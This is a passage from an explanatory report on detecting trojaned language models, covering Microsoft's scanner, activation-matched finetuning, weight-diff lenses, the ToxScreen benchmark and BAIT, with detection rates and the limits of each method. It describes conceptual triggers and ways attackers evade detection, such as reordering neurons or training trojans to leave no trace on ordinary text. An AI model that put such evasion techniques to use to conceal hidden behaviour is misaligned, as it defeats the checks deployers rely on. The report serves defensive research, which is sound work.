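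### Scanning a whole repository

Microsoft designed its scanner for large public collections of models, where even a low rate of false alarms matters. Suppose a repository has a million models, 100 of them trojaned, and a scanner catches 88% of trojans and wrongly flags 1% of clean models. It will flag 88 trojaned models and about 10,000 clean ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred will be real. At the usual 95% confidence level, the test on 13 clean models can't rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 21%.

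TrojAI's own scans of public repositories, which found no coordinated attack, could have missed a trojan with a conceptual trigger and a varying reply.

### Triggers that depend on meaning

Such a trojan may also leave little for Microsoft's scanner to extract. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a trojan they had trained. Only one of 512 samples from the model revealed the trigger's topic. They did not run the full scanner, but the result makes sense because the model has no fixed phrase to memorize if every poisoned example expresses the trigger in different words.

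Their own method requires a public model that the defender believes to be clean, though it can come from a different family. The defender fine-tunes this model until its internal activity matches the suspect's on about 10,000 ordinary prompts:

$$\min_\theta \sum_x \sum_l \big\| h_l^{\theta}(x) - h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big\|^2$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $l$ is a layer, and $h$ is the activity in that layer. The prompts almost certainly contain no triggers, so the copy learns the suspect model's ordinary behavior but not its trojan. The defender then runs both models on a larger set of prompts and reads the ones on which they differ most. The models should also differ on prompts close in meaning to the trigger, so the defender may get a hint even if no prompt contains it.

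In one test, the trojan made the model quote Voldemort when a user was obsessively enthusiastic about Harry Potter, but not when a user merely mentioned the books. The difference between the two models was 204 standard deviations above normal on triggered prompts and 3.7 on prompts that nearly matched the trigger. Another trojan made the model favor redistribution when a user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position. For this trojan, the figures were 7.0 and 3.7, so the trigger stood out much less.

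Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of prompts and scored the top ten on a scale where 1 means the most relevant groups come first. The score was 0.74 for the Harry Potter trojan and 0.32 for the redistribution trojan, compared with about 0.02 for a random order. A language model wrote the prompts without knowing about any trojan, but the researchers had asked it for a few groups related to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. The method can only find what is in the collection. It also produces a ranking for every model, clean or not, so somebody has to decide whether the top prompts are suspicious.

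Conceptual triggers can be hard to find even when the trojan's behavior is known. On the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Qin, Hua and colleagues describe searching for triggers such as "the year is 2028" when they already knew what the trojan did. They looked for changes to the model's internal activity that produced the behavior, then tried to identify the concepts behind those changes. The method worked on simple trojans but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead describes training a poisoned model to state its own trigger.

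### Comparing a model with its original

Many shared models are fine-tuned copies of a published one, and a defender who has the original can look at what changed. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compares several ways of doing this on trojaned versions of a Qwen model with 4 billion weights.

Their most successful method subtracts the original weights from the suspect's, as Peraton Labs' linear detector did, but it doesn't need a collection of labelled models. It finds the direction $u$ in which the changed weights push the activity of a layer most strongly and translates that direction into words:

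$$\text{scores} = \operatorname{softmax}\big(W_U \operatorname{norm}(J u)\big)$$

The matrix $J$ describes how a small change in this layer affects the last one, averaged over ordinary text. $W_U$ is the part of the model that turns the last layer's activity into a score for each token. If the trojan makes the model talk about whales, "whale" should be near the top of the list.

In 11 of 12 tests, a word that named the trojan's behavior was among the first ten listed. But the researchers knew which word to look for, whereas a defender would have to pick it out of the lists for all the layers. The method also fails if an attacker reorders the neurons, which makes the subtraction meaningless. Reordering doesn't affect methods that compare the two models' activity or output on ordinary text, but those fail if the attacker trains the trojan to leave no trace on such text.

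Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Some apparent discoveries also turned up in the controls. For instance, one method ranked the trigger just as high in a control model as in the trojaned one. Without such controls, a comparison may show that a model has been fine-tuned but not that it contains a trojan.

### When the defender knows only the behavior

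*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for cases where a company is worried about one particular behavior, such as helping with dangerous requests, and has no clean copy of the model. It contains about 800 trojaned models with 1 to 70 billion weights. Some have triggers like the word "pls" or a sentence about the year, while others respond to a prompt written in Gen Z slang or to any mention of a certain person.

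Three methods that used gradients to search for a trigger never found the planted one. They found jailbreaks instead, which can work whether or not a model has a trojan. Easily imitated road signs caused the same difficulty in TrojAI's image rounds. Hughes and colleagues report that trojans and jailbreaks work through different mechanisms inside the model, which helped them filter out many false triggers. They also found that poisoning made some models unusually easy to jailbreak, which can itself be a warning sign.

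A simple search through a list of candidate strings did much better. It inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by how often the unwanted behavior appeared. It found the trigger wherever the trojan worked well, but the researchers had put the trigger on the list, along with about 24,000 random tokens. A defender could search for a one-token trigger such as "pls" by trying every token in the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 150 prompts for each, that takes 4.8 million replies. Searching for a two-token trigger takes about 154 billion, and searching for a whole sentence is impractical, which is the sense in which Reese and colleagues' "computationally infeasible" is accurate.

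The table compares what the methods require.

| Method | Clean model needed | What else the defender needs | Largest models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAIT | no | a reply that hardly varies | 70B |
| Microsoft's scanner | no | memorized examples with a fixed trigger | 14B |
| Haselhorst and colleagues | yes, from any family | prompts close to the trigger in meaning | mostly 7B |
| Petrowitsch and colleagues | yes, the exact original | someone to interpret the word lists | 4B |
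| Look-up in *ToxScreen* | no | the behavior, and a list that includes the trigger | 70B |

### Tests on the largest models

The largest models in these tests have 70 billion weights. TrojAI tested only far smaller models. Reese and colleagues list frontier models, reasoning models and AI agents among the areas the program did not evaluate, and give more than 7 billion weights as an example of frontier size. Microsoft's tests included reasoning models, but none above 14 billion weights. BAIT's scan of three OpenAI models is probably the closest to a test on a leading company's product. BAIT's developers had trojaned the models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, but three models with fixed replies are too few to estimate a detection rate.

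So far, the type of trigger and reply has affected detection more than model size has. Microsoft's scanner found 5 of 6 trojans in the smallest models and 10 of 12 in the 8-billion-weight Llama models, and BAIT worked on the few 70-billion-weight models in its tests. But the larger models had simple trojans, and the most varied triggers and replies appeared mostly in smaller models, so the tests provide little evidence about whether the methods would find a subtle trojan in a large model.

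### Uptake and recommendations

IARPA wanted TrojAI to deliver software that organizations could easily integrate and use to check models before deployment. The final report's chapter on commercial and governmental impact doesn't name any organization that uses it this way. Most of the known use is in research. Program manager Kristopher Reese told SIGNAL Media shortly before the program closed that its teams had published more than 150 papers. He also said that the Alan Turing Institute, which was outside the program, had used TrojAI data to develop a kind of firewall for game-playing agents and similar models. Reese hoped for a commercial antivirus program for AI models and a testing organization like Underwriters Laboratories, which certifies the safety of electrical products.

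The final report recommends that organizations set up a dedicated red team or a certification body to test models before critical use. It also calls for more research and for several layers of protection, including checks on where data and models come from, filters on inputs, and monitoring after deployment. Using several layers makes sense because a model that passes a scan may still contain a trojan the scanner wasn't built to find.

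Some of the program's technical findings would affect how a certifier works. Combining detectors from different teams gave better results than combining those of a single team, although the gains were less consistent on the holdout models. Many detectors worked well despite changes in network design or source data but were very sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate, which a vendor may not disclose. For buyers without labelled examples, Reese and colleagues highlight a method that trains several "student" models to imitate the suspect model, then tests statistically for the discrepancies that appear between them when the suspect model is trojaned.

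Reese and colleagues also write that TrojAI engaged outside researchers less than they had hoped, and that it "feels" as if the program is ending too soon. They expect other IARPA and DARPA programs to continue the work but don't name any. DARPA's SABER is one candidate, but it excludes language models.

In a press article, *Trojan force*, Sawers (2026) connected the report to concerns about Chinese open-weight models such as DeepSeek's, because Chinese law requires companies to support state intelligence work. The article cites no evidence of a trojan in any of these models. Microsoft already offers a commercial scan for widely used models on its Foundry platform, but that service looks for malicious code in the model files. The company presents its trojan scanner as research, for use alongside other defenses.
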